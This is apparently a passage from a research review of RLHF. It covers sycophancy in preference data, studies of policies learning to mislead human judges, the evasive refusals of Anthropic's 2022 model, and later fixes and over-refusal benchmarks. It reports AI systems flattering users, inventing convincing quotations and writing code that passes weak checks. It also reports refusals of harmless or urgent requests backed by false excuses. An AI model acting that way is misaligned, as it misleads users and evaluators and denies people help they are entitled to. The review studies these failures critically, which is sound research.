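Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for one particular bias in hh-rlhf. Sycophancy means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a mistaken belief. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a simple model of the workers' choices:

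$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is that feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in score split into readable parts. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

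Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response people preferred, although in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was a stronger one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a lead of 0.24 points on the preference model's scale. These small leads add up: a response with three of them would be preferred 67% of the time, and training can push a policy toward all of them at once.

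This analysis is limited because agreeing with someone is often the right thing to do. GPT-4 judged which response better fitted the person's stated or implied "preferences, biases, and beliefs". A meatless recipe for a vegetarian meets this criterion as well as an answer that endorses a conspiracy theory to someone who believes it.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They took 18,060 hh-rlhf comparisons in which the user had made at least one claim, and used a language model to rate how far each response agreed with the user and whether the claim deserved agreement. The model's ratings matched those of a majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

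| | Preferred response | Rejected response | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% |
| The only one to agree inappropriately | 8.8% | 6.4% | 84.8% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these results weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The preference for agreeable responses was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but only 3.4 points when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. It was 12.5 points when the stakes were low and 2.9 points when they were high.

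However, the gap in the second row of the table, between 8.8% and 6.4%, is small mainly because the two responses rarely differed in this way. When they did differ, workers chose the inappropriate agreement 58% of the time, about as often as they chose the more agreeable response in general (59%). Reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of response common, so the 58% figure matters more for training than the small gap. But these percentages don't control for other features of the responses, and workers may have chosen the inappropriately agreeable ones for some other reason, such as better writing.

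Other biases depend on who is judging. Movva and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that the hh-rlhf workers disliked informality and jokes, while Reddit users liked them. Anthropic trained its preference models on Reddit votes first and then on the workers' judgments, so the training data contained conflicting preferences.

### From biased labels to biased policies

A bias in the labels can affect a policy only if the preference model learns it. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, which had learned partly from the same comparisons. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they paired a persuasive answer that agreed with it and an answer that corrected it. The preference model favoured the agreeing answer over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually favoured a correction that also explained the mistake,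 but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Workers without internet access also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

This was a tough test, because the researchers had used another preference model to pick each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts. In ordinary use, choosing the best of up to 32 responses with the Claude 2 preference model reduced some kinds of sycophancy. But during reinforcement learning, the language model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. It was already sycophantic when this training began, so human preferences can't be the only cause.

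A preference model can also acquire a bias that people don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features such as wordiness had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences, but −0.12 with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of the evaluations. Unlike a bias that workers share with the model, this learning error would show up when the model's predictions are compared with the workers' choices.

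### Whether training makes errors harder for people to spot

If workers can't detect some errors, a policy might learn to make those errors, and its Elo score from the workers would rise without any real improvement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. After the model had gone through RLHF, 35 people recruited through Upwork had up to three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had up to ten minutes to judge each program.

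For the question-answering task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
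|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of more of the model's answers after it was trained, although the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Less effort from the students can't explain it either, because they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and it wrote tangled programs that passed every test the students thought of but failed the full set of tests.

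Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found flaws that weakened the evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The code cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward model was not given the text, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

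Chandna and colleagues then reran the question-answering task with the general reward. They restored the full text for both models, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy's accuracy had stayed near 50%. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the other changes also mattered. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the tests with people.

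Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because human judges often can't check a long source either. Their paper did not mention this limit, though, and it changes what the experiment can show. People did accept more wrong answers after training, but in the question-answering task the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it. This makes the task a poor model of RLHF on questions that the policy can answer and the judge can check, though a better model of a worker rewarding an answer for its links without clicking on them. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a familiar example.

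## Evasive answers in the trained models

Some of the faults that RLHF produced were obvious to anyone who used the models. Earlier in the project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. For example, if a user expressed any displeasure, these policies recommended therapy or other professional help. This made the models much less useful. The researchers reduced the problem before publication, but traces of it remain in the final model.

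### Replies from the final model

The researchers published the final model's replies to 40 sensitive questions from an earlier project called PALMS and to some prompts from other papers. As in the comparison with professional writers, they used the middle-ranked of 17 replies to each prompt.

In nine of the 40 replies, the model says it doesn't understand the question. Some of these questions are loaded, such as whether you can trust Asians, but others are urgent and clear. Asked what to do if you don't want to live anymore, the model replies, "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question. Can you clarify please?" It gives nearly the same answer to someone who says their aunt ties them to a radiator.

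The model probably understood these questions, since it gave detailed and sympathetic advice to a depressed user, one whose husband hit them and one whose teacher was abusing them. It also gave false excuses for some of its other refusals. When a user wanted to steal from a grocery store, the model described itself as a chatbot for "simple product queries", although its training covered any task that involved text.

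The model was not consistently cautious. It recommended a dose of oregano and clove oil for a kidney infection, which usually needs antibiotics. Its evasiveness seems to have depended more on how alarming a question sounded than on how much harm an answer could do.

The paper prints only one reply per question, which gives a rough idea of how often the model was evasive and probably understates it. The model sometimes responded to a sensitive question by ending the conversation without writing anything, and the researchers excluded these empty replies when they picked the median reply to print.

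### What the red-teaming labels taught

Bai and colleagues expected harmlessness to be easier to learn than helpfulness, because a policy only has to recognise a harmful request and write something like "I can't answer that" to score well on a red-teaming prompt. Being helpful is much harder, since every request needs a different answer.

The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. Their data contained few examples of this because the red-teamers picked the more harmful response at each turn, and the conversation continued from there. If one reply was thoughtful and the other harmful, the thoughtful one counted as better in training, but the next turn followed the harmful one. The data therefore rarely showed how to handle a harmful request well over several turns. The researchers believed the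 models could learn from it what not to do, but not what to do instead.

The instruction also gave red-teamers no reason to reward a good explanation. Suppose one response flatly refuses to discuss a bank robbery and the other explains why robbing a bank is a bad idea. Neither helps the robber, but the second talks about the robbery, so a worker looking for the more harmful response may well pick it. In training, the explanation counts as the worse response. If the worker sees little difference and marks the weakest preference, the researchers discard the comparison. Either way, the preference model doesn't learn that the explanation is better.

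One possible solution is to ask red-teamers to choose the less harmful response. The researchers tried this in early versions of the experiment, but some workers found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while rewarding good behaviour, which often led to errors in the data. In later work, the researchers planned to write clearer instructions and have workers choose the best possible response.

### Over-optimisation or the wrong target

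Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised their policies for harmlessness and under-optimised them for helpfulness. Their main evidence is two plots of scores from a 52-billion-parameter preference model, one for the responses in the comparison data and one for a policy as it trained against that model. The policy's score rose into the upper tail of the red-teaming data on held-out red-teaming prompts, but stayed well within the range of the helpfulness data on helpfulness prompts. The researchers expected such a policy to be very hard to provoke but not very helpful.

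A score in the upper tail may be unreliable, because the preference model has seen few examples there. But the plots fit another explanation equally well. If a flat refusal is the least harmful response under the workers' instructions, a policy that refuses every harmful request should score near the top. The preference model would then have correctly learned the wrong target. That would be a labelling error, even though the workers followed their instructions.

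A direct test would show workers the policy's refusals next to more engaged replies, under the original instruction. The workers would often disagree with the preference model's ranking if it overrated refusals, but agree with it if the target was wrong. Bai and colleagues don't report such a test. They considered collecting more red-teaming data to fill out the upper tail, but doubted it would solve the problem, because a refusal that already counts as the least harmful response is hard to improve on. That reasoning supports the explanation that the target was wrong, so their account includes both explanations.

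*Constitutional AI*, published that December, provides further evidence. Its researchers trained a new helpful and harmless policy on human labels from the same period and measured its harmlessness in two ways:

- A language model predicted how successful a red-teamer would feel in getting harmful content out of the policy. By this measure, the policy became steadily less harmful during training.
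- Workers compared its responses with those of other models. This time they had a new instruction to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. By this measure, the policy got worse late in training.

The researchers suspected that the second score fell because the policy was becoming more evasive. On this reading, the policy kept improving at what the old labels rewarded and scored worse only once evasiveness counted as a fault. This supports the wrong-target explanation, although the two measures also used different prompts and judges. The researchers concluded that the evasiveness ultimately arose because workers had rewarded it.

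A wrong target is a less convincing explanation for the advice to seek therapy. Someone who is mildly annoyed hasn't made a harmful request, and it is hard to believe that workers in the helpfulness task wanted to hear about therapy every time. The policy may instead have found a reply that the preference model overrated, or it may never have learned to tell a complaint from a dangerous request. My best guess is that the labels made refusal the target and heavy training spread cautious replies to questions where they didn't belong.

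### Training on more helpfulness prompts

Bai and colleagues partly fixed the evasiveness by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts when they trained the policy. This didn't change the labels or how the preference model scored a given response, so the preference model still rewarded evasive answers.

A simple calculation shows why it could still help. Suppose a policy can't distinguish dangerous requests from harmless questions that sound similar, so it has to treat them all alike. Compared with answering, refusing earns 3 extra points when the request is dangerous and loses 1 point when it is harmless. If a share $h$ of these prompts is dangerous, refusing pays on average when

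$$3h > 1 - h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad h > \tfrac{1}{4}$$

With 40 dangerous prompts and 60 harmless ones, $h$ is 40% and the policy does best by refusing everything. Adding 120 harmless prompts lowers $h$ to 18%, and the policy then does best by answering everything, including the dangerous requests. The new mixture therefore replaces refusals of harmless prompts with answers to dangerous ones, unless the policy also gets better at telling the two apart.

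The final model shows signs of this trade-off. During its training, the researchers measured how often the policy gave the better response in held-out pairs a higher average log-probability. This rate did not seem to improve on the red-teaming pairs, and they suspected that the large share of helpfulness prompts was the reason. Workers still found the final model much less harmful than the one trained for helpfulness alone. The researchers could produce models that avoided every sensitive topic or models that almost always engaged by adjusting the balance. Preference models trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and red-teaming data showed a similar tension. The weekly rounds added no red-teaming comparisons that could have taught a better way to refuse.

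### Replacing the harmlessness labels

*Constitutional AI* describes a more thorough change, in which a language model replaced people in labelling responses for harmlessness. First, a model trained only for helpfulness answered harmful prompts, usually badly. It then criticised each answer against a written principle and rewrote it. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers and had it produce two responses to each prompt. Another model chose between them using one of 16 principles, picked at random. The researchers then trained the preference model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness.

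None of the 16 principles explicitly forbids evasion, but several favour qualities that a flat refusal lacks. Under one, the better response is the one that "answers the human's query" in a friendlier and more conscientious way, and under another it is the most thoughtful and respectful answer. The responses being compared probably mattered too. The rewritten answers were rarely evasive, so a model trained on them would seldom have produced a flat refusal as one of the two options.

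The researchers report that the resulting policy was "virtually never evasive". When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the policy trained on human labels wouldn't respond, while the new one described research on racial bias in the justice system. The older type of policy also refused to suggest a career path for a woman. However, the evidence for this improvement is a set of sample replies rather than a count of evasive ones. The new policy also did better when workers compared the two for harmlessness, but workers were told to prefer engaged responses only in those tests. The labels used to train the older type of policy probably rewarded evasion.

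Changing the labels didn't prevent over-optimisation. When the researchers trained the new policies for too long, some became overly harsh, and others added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to red-teaming prompts. One published sample, a reply to the question about trusting Asians, ends by suggesting therapy.

The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage preachy or accusatory responses, which helped. When the labelling model reasoned in writing before it chose, it usually gave its choice a probability of almost 100%, and policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% preference corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points between two scores, and a 60% preference to a gap of only 0.4. Smaller gaps reduce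 the extra reward a policy can get from an extreme reply.

### Rewarding a useful refusal

In August 2025, OpenAI published a method that builds something like the hostage negotiator into the reward. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each response to a safety-related prompt twice and multiply the results:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here $s$ is safety, from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ is helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives. Made-up scores for a dangerous request show the effect.

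| Response | Helpfulness, $h$ | Safety, $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A flat refusal is still better than dangerous instructions, but it is no longer the best available response. The method is also based on what the model writes instead of what the user seems to intend. OpenAI's older o3 model, which was trained to refuse based on the user's apparent intent, gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material when the request sounded professional, but refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5, trained with the new method, withheld the details when the request sounded professional, but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

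To test the method, the researchers trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one with the new reward. They compared the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and a language model judged the responses. The new reward improved safety on prompts whose purpose was unclear and kept it about the same on openly malicious ones. On malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a four-point scale.

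That last gain partly reflects the scoring scale, which gives a flat refusal 1 point, safety education 2 points and concrete alternatives 3 points. The training rewarded much the same things. The averages also leave out unsafe responses, so the two models' scores can cover different sets of prompts. A separate test with human reviewers is better evidence. The reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the new model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

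OpenAI's change was part of a wider trend. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. But OpenAI's reward still measures helpfulness with a learned score, so a policy could learn to add alternatives that score highly but that users don't want, much as the *Constitutional AI* policies learned to add reassurance.

### Measuring excessive refusal

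Researchers now usually call this problem over-refusal and measure it with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A typical example, from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is a question about how to "kill a python process", which means stopping a computer program. Safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often tends to make it refuse these harmless prompts more often too.

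XSTest and OR-Bench are two common tests for over-refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 harmless prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. A language model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of responses labeled as either kind of refusal. This rate doesn't capture differences between refusals, so *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-level scale, which runs from a full answer to a response that scolds the user or ends the conversation. Neither measure is designed to detect a policy that answers every question but also recommends therapy every time.

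Alarming words seem to cause many of the refusals. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, identified the words in harmless prompts that triggered refusals in four Llama models. Without retraining, the models answered substantially more often when told to ignore those words, when given rephrased prompts, or when their attention was shifted away from the words. The models could evidently answer the questions already, so the problem lay in how they recognised danger.

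The older tests are now too easy for leading text models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six current models got close to the best possible results on them. Models that take spoken input still do much worse. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Every model's average refusal rate fell when the researchers added a written description of the background, so missing context explains some of these refusals.

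Anthropic's reports from 2026 show similarly mixed results. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very rarely over-refused on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. In the same report, it described some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it largely addressed by changing the instructions that its chat product gives the model. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't guarantee a good answer to the kind of question that the 2022 model dodged. Anthropic also reported that, in cybersecurity tests for its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more harmless ones.

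Some refusals no longer come from the trained policy. Fable 5 has separate safety filters for biology and cybersecurity, and when one is triggered, a weaker model can answer instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, but describes the filters as quite sensitive. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw the switch on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes them as one model with different levels of safeguards. Two versions of the same model can therefore have very different refusal rates, and refusal counts alone don't show whether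 the training reward or a filter caused the refusals.

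## Fresh feedback on the newest models as a remedy

Training on more helpfulness prompts made the policies less evasive, but it did not fix the preference model's unreliability at high scores. Bai and colleagues thought the preference model was unreliable there because it had seen too few high-scoring responses. Policies trained to earn high scores are a good source of such responses, so the researchers had workers compare responses from their newest policies and trained the next preference model on the results.

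Suppose a preference model overrates answers that end with a cheerful offer of more help. Few of the starting model's answers end that way, so the training data has few comparisons that could correct the error, and the policy learns to add the offer to nearly every answer. Workers then compare answers with and without the offer and choose each about equally often. The next preference model can learn from those choices that the offer doesn't improve an answer.

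This works only if workers compare an answer that ends with the offer to one that doesn't. If both answers end with the offer, the worker's choice doesn't show how much they value it.

### Five weeks of new comparisons

Each round took about a week. The researchers trained the best policy they could, had workers talk to it and compare its responses, and mixed the new comparisons with the old ones. They then trained new preference models and new policies. They called this iterated online training, although "online" usually means that the same model keeps learning as data arrives, which they did not try. Training from scratch takes more computing power, but the new policy doesn't inherit behavior that the last one learned from a flawed reward.

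The researchers worried that RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so a single trained policy would give workers many pairs of similar answers. They partly addressed this by deploying several policies at once, taken from different weeks and from different points in a training run. An older policy that rarely makes a cheerful offer could then appear beside a newer one that always does. This also let them check whether the newer policies were better.

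Over the five weeks, the workers made 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. When the researchers scored held-out responses with the final preference model, the trained policies' responses scored highest, followed by those from rejection sampling and then the starting model. The procedure therefore collected high-scoring responses, as intended. But those responses weren't necessarily better, because a preference model that overrated the policies would produce the same result.

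The final preference model was also less accurate on comparisons from the trained policies than on the older comparisons. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that the responses had become harder to tell apart. They expected online training to beat rejection sampling in the long run.

### The controlled experiment

Workers clearly preferred the final policies to policies trained on the static dataset, but the final policies had advantages besides fresh feedback. Their preference model was trained on about 20% more comparisons and could process conversations twice as long. Their reinforcement learning also reused each sample four times instead of once, which tends to make training more stable.

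Bai and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test with two 52-billion-parameter policies, each with its own preference model. They trained the preference models on nearly the same number of comparisons.

| Source of the comparisons | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 15,000 |
| Rejection sampling | none | 15,000 |
| Trained policies | none | 15,000 |

Both runs used the same settings and trained only for helpfulness. Workers compared snapshots of the two policies and clearly preferred those from the second run. The amount of data can't explain this, so the newer comparisons themselves must have been more useful.

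It is less clear what produced the second run's benefit. A third of its data came from rejection sampling, which may have provided much of the benefit without any trained policy. An additional run, using only comparisons from the starting model and rejection sampling, would have separated the effect of rejection sampling from that of the trained policies. The second run's data also came from a wider variety of models, and variety might help even if the responses are no better.

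The two policies also trained on different prompts. Each used the conversations in its own comparisons, plus some written by a language model. In the later conversations, better models had written the assistant's earlier replies, as is also the case when workers test two trained policies against each other. The second policy's training conversations were therefore probably more like the test. That could matter a lot, because a change of conversations accounted for much of the gap between predicted and actual Elo scores.

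Bai and colleagues also expected that worker quality had improved during the project, which would favour the second run because all of the first run's comparisons came from the early model. They thought experienced workers might also drift towards more esoteric conversations, but it is hard to say which run that would favour.

None of this directly tests the original hypothesis that new data would improve calibration at high scores. To test it, the researchers could have given an old and a new preference model the same held-out comparisons from trained policies and checked each model's predicted preference rates among the high-scoring pairs. The final preference model still overestimated how much its policies had improved. Weekly feedback shortens the delay in collecting new comparisons, but some overestimation is probably unavoidable. The preference model learns from last week's policies,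 and this week's policy then trains against it and starts writing responses that nobody has compared.

There was another limit besides the shortage of data. The final policy ranked held-out pairs of responses by average log-probability less accurately than the preference models ranked them by score. The policy had apparently not learned everything it could from the preference model, and the researchers suggested that their reinforcement learning could be improved.

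The weekly rounds included no red-teaming, so the study tested the remedy only for helpfulness.

### A formula for repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues did not run repeated rounds, but they used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict what would happen. A single run that moves the policy a distance $d$ (the square root of the KL divergence) earns a gold score of $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$. Now split the distance into $k$ rounds of length $d/k$, each with a new reward model. The total is

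$$R_k(d) = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

The last term, $\beta d \log k$, is the gain from using several rounds. It is largest when $\beta$ is large, which is when over-optimisation is worst.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the made-up values used earlier, a single run peaks at a gold score of 1.36, at a distance of 2.7. Covering the same distance in two rounds gives 2.30, and four rounds give 3.24. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.94.

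The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Taken literally, it implies that each new reward model returns the policy to the start of the curve, so the policy can climb to the peak repeatedly, and ten rounds would reach ten times the gold score of one round. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds and called for research on where that happens. The formula also describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended, while Anthropic's policies started again each time.

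The gain involves only $\beta$, which Gao and colleagues mostly attribute to responses outside the reward model's training data. Other errors, such as random noise in the scores, reduce $\alpha$, and on this account extra rounds do not correct them. Another such error arises when a feature correlates with quality without causing it. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy can then write longer answers that contain no more information.

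That part of the prediction may be too pessimistic, because it follows from the assumption that $\alpha$ never changes. Workers who see long, empty answers can reject them, and the next reward model can learn from those choices. Pooling several rounds of comparisons should also average out some of the noise. Labelling error is a harder case, and the formula leaves it out.

### Four simulated rounds

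In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated the whole process with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold model stood in for people. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers then trained a new reward model and a new policy. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

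Over-optimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting model, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came early, and for most methods it levelled off after three rounds.

Wolf and colleagues compared several ways to carry information from one round to the next.

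| What carries over | Options tested | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Everything pooled |
| Reward models | Newest only, a combination of their scores, or an average of their weights | Newest only, trained on the pooled data |
| Starting point for the policy | Previous policy, a point part of the way towards it, or the original model | Original model |

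The best combination is essentially Anthropic's 2022 procedure. Combining the scores of several reward models worked nearly as well by the fourth round, but only with the larger reward models.

The starting point made a big difference. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues put this down to falling entropy, since a policy that writes nearly the same answer every time gives a better reward model few alternatives to reinforce.

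Pooling also gives the reward model more data, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000. The other two ways of handling comparisons kept the number at 1,000, which makes them closer to Anthropic's controlled experiment. Both still did much better in the fourth round than in the first. The same gold model judged every round, so a change in the workers can't explain the gain. This is probably the cleanest evidence that comparisons of newer responses are more useful than the same number of old ones.

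The size of the gain may not carry over to larger systems. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. A first round with 1,000 comparisons may therefore have left more room for improvement than usual, whereas Anthropic began its weekly rounds with about 140,000.

Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method. In every round, the reward model's scores diverged from the gold model's again once the policy had moved far enough from the data. This divergence was all due to learning error, because the simulation had no labelling errors.

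### Weekly feedback at a larger scale

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar schedule for Meta's chat models. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions with RLHF. The paper warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on responses from a newer model. To prevent this, Meta gathered comparisons from the latest version before training the next. The two responses in each pair came from different variants of the model to increase variety. The comparisons covered both helpfulness and safety, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each.

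Meta's researchers also found that new data alone isn't enough. When they trained the third version of their model only on the second version's best responses, it got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed the problem. Unlike Anthropic, Meta used the old data to train the policy to imitate responses directly, but discarding old data did harm in both cases.

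To check for over-optimisation, Meta's researchers trained a second, more general reward model on public comparisons and looked for divergence between its scores and those of their main reward models. They found none and suggested that the regular updates may have helped, but they had no version without updates to compare against. The check resembles Anthropic's use of a test preference model and has a similar weakness, because Meta's main reward models had also learned partly from public comparisons.

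Other judges favoured Llama 2 less than Meta's own reward models did. GPT-4 preferred the latest version to ChatGPT just over 60% of the time. Human raters, who saw a different set of prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of cases and ChatGPT in about 32%, and called the rest ties. The different prompts may explain some of the gap, but it looks much like the overestimate in Anthropic's study.

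### Updating after every batch

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most RLHF systems as offline, meaning that their developers collect comparisons once, from a fixed model, rather than repeatedly. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, measured how much data this wastes. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model and simulated people's choices with a much larger reward model, itself trained on human feedback.

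The periodic method follows Anthropic's, retraining everything from scratch after every 25,600 choices. Shorter periods work better but require retraining all the models more often. The online method avoids this retraining by adjusting the existing reward model and policy slightly after every 64 choices.

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues changed the policy's training signal to the predicted probability that a response beats its alternative, minus one half. A response with a predicted 70% chance of winning therefore gets +0.2, and its alternative gets −0.2. They added a small positive constant to both, and the collapse stopped. Unlike the raw preference-model score that Anthropic used, this signal can't grow without limit.

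The best version also estimates how uncertain the reward model is and uses the estimate to decide which responses to compare. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that ordinary online training instead relies on the policy's own randomness to produce new kinds of response, and that training tends to reduce this randomness. With the uncertainty estimate, fewer than 20,000 choices gave results as good as 200,000 did offline. Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices would match a billion, but none of their experiments used more than 200,000.

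The same simulated judge made the choices and graded the final policies. A tenfold saving therefore means the policy learned this judge's preferences with a tenth of the data. If the judge scored flattering answers too highly, the policy would have learned to flatter faster too, and its grades would have gone up.

Developers can also make better use of the comparisons they already have. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly corrects the reward model for the current policy's responses without new labels. It led to a higher final reward than standard training. This costs much less than collecting feedback every week, but developers can't learn from old comparisons what people would think of a kind of response that doesn't appear in them.

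### Fresh feedback with an old bias

More comparisons don't remove a bias that most workers share, and they can strengthen its effect on the policy.

In Anthropic's helpfulness data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when only one of two responses agreed inappropriately, workers chose it 58% of the time. If this reflects a real preference for such agreement, the Bradley–Terry model gives that response a score 0.32 points higher. A preference model trained on few examples might estimate the difference as anywhere from well below zero to well above it. With thousands more examples, the estimate will settle near 0.32, although the designers would want it to be negative. The extra data reduces learning error but gives the policy a reliable reward for agreeing when it shouldn't.

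Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among several changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

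This feedback was recent and came from people who used the product, so a shortage of relevant data was not the obvious problem. The tests before release didn't catch the fault. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the update because of the users' reaction. The extra reward and the user trial both depended on whether people liked the replies, so they shared a weakness, much as Anthropic's train and test preference models could share an error.

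The case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A rating given seconds after a reply can't record whether the advice turned out well. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over testers' concerns even when user trials look good.

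Meta also trains on signals from users, with some precautions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will give a reply a "Love" reaction. Training combines its score with those of two other reward models, one for helpfulness, based on expert annotators' choices, and one for safety.

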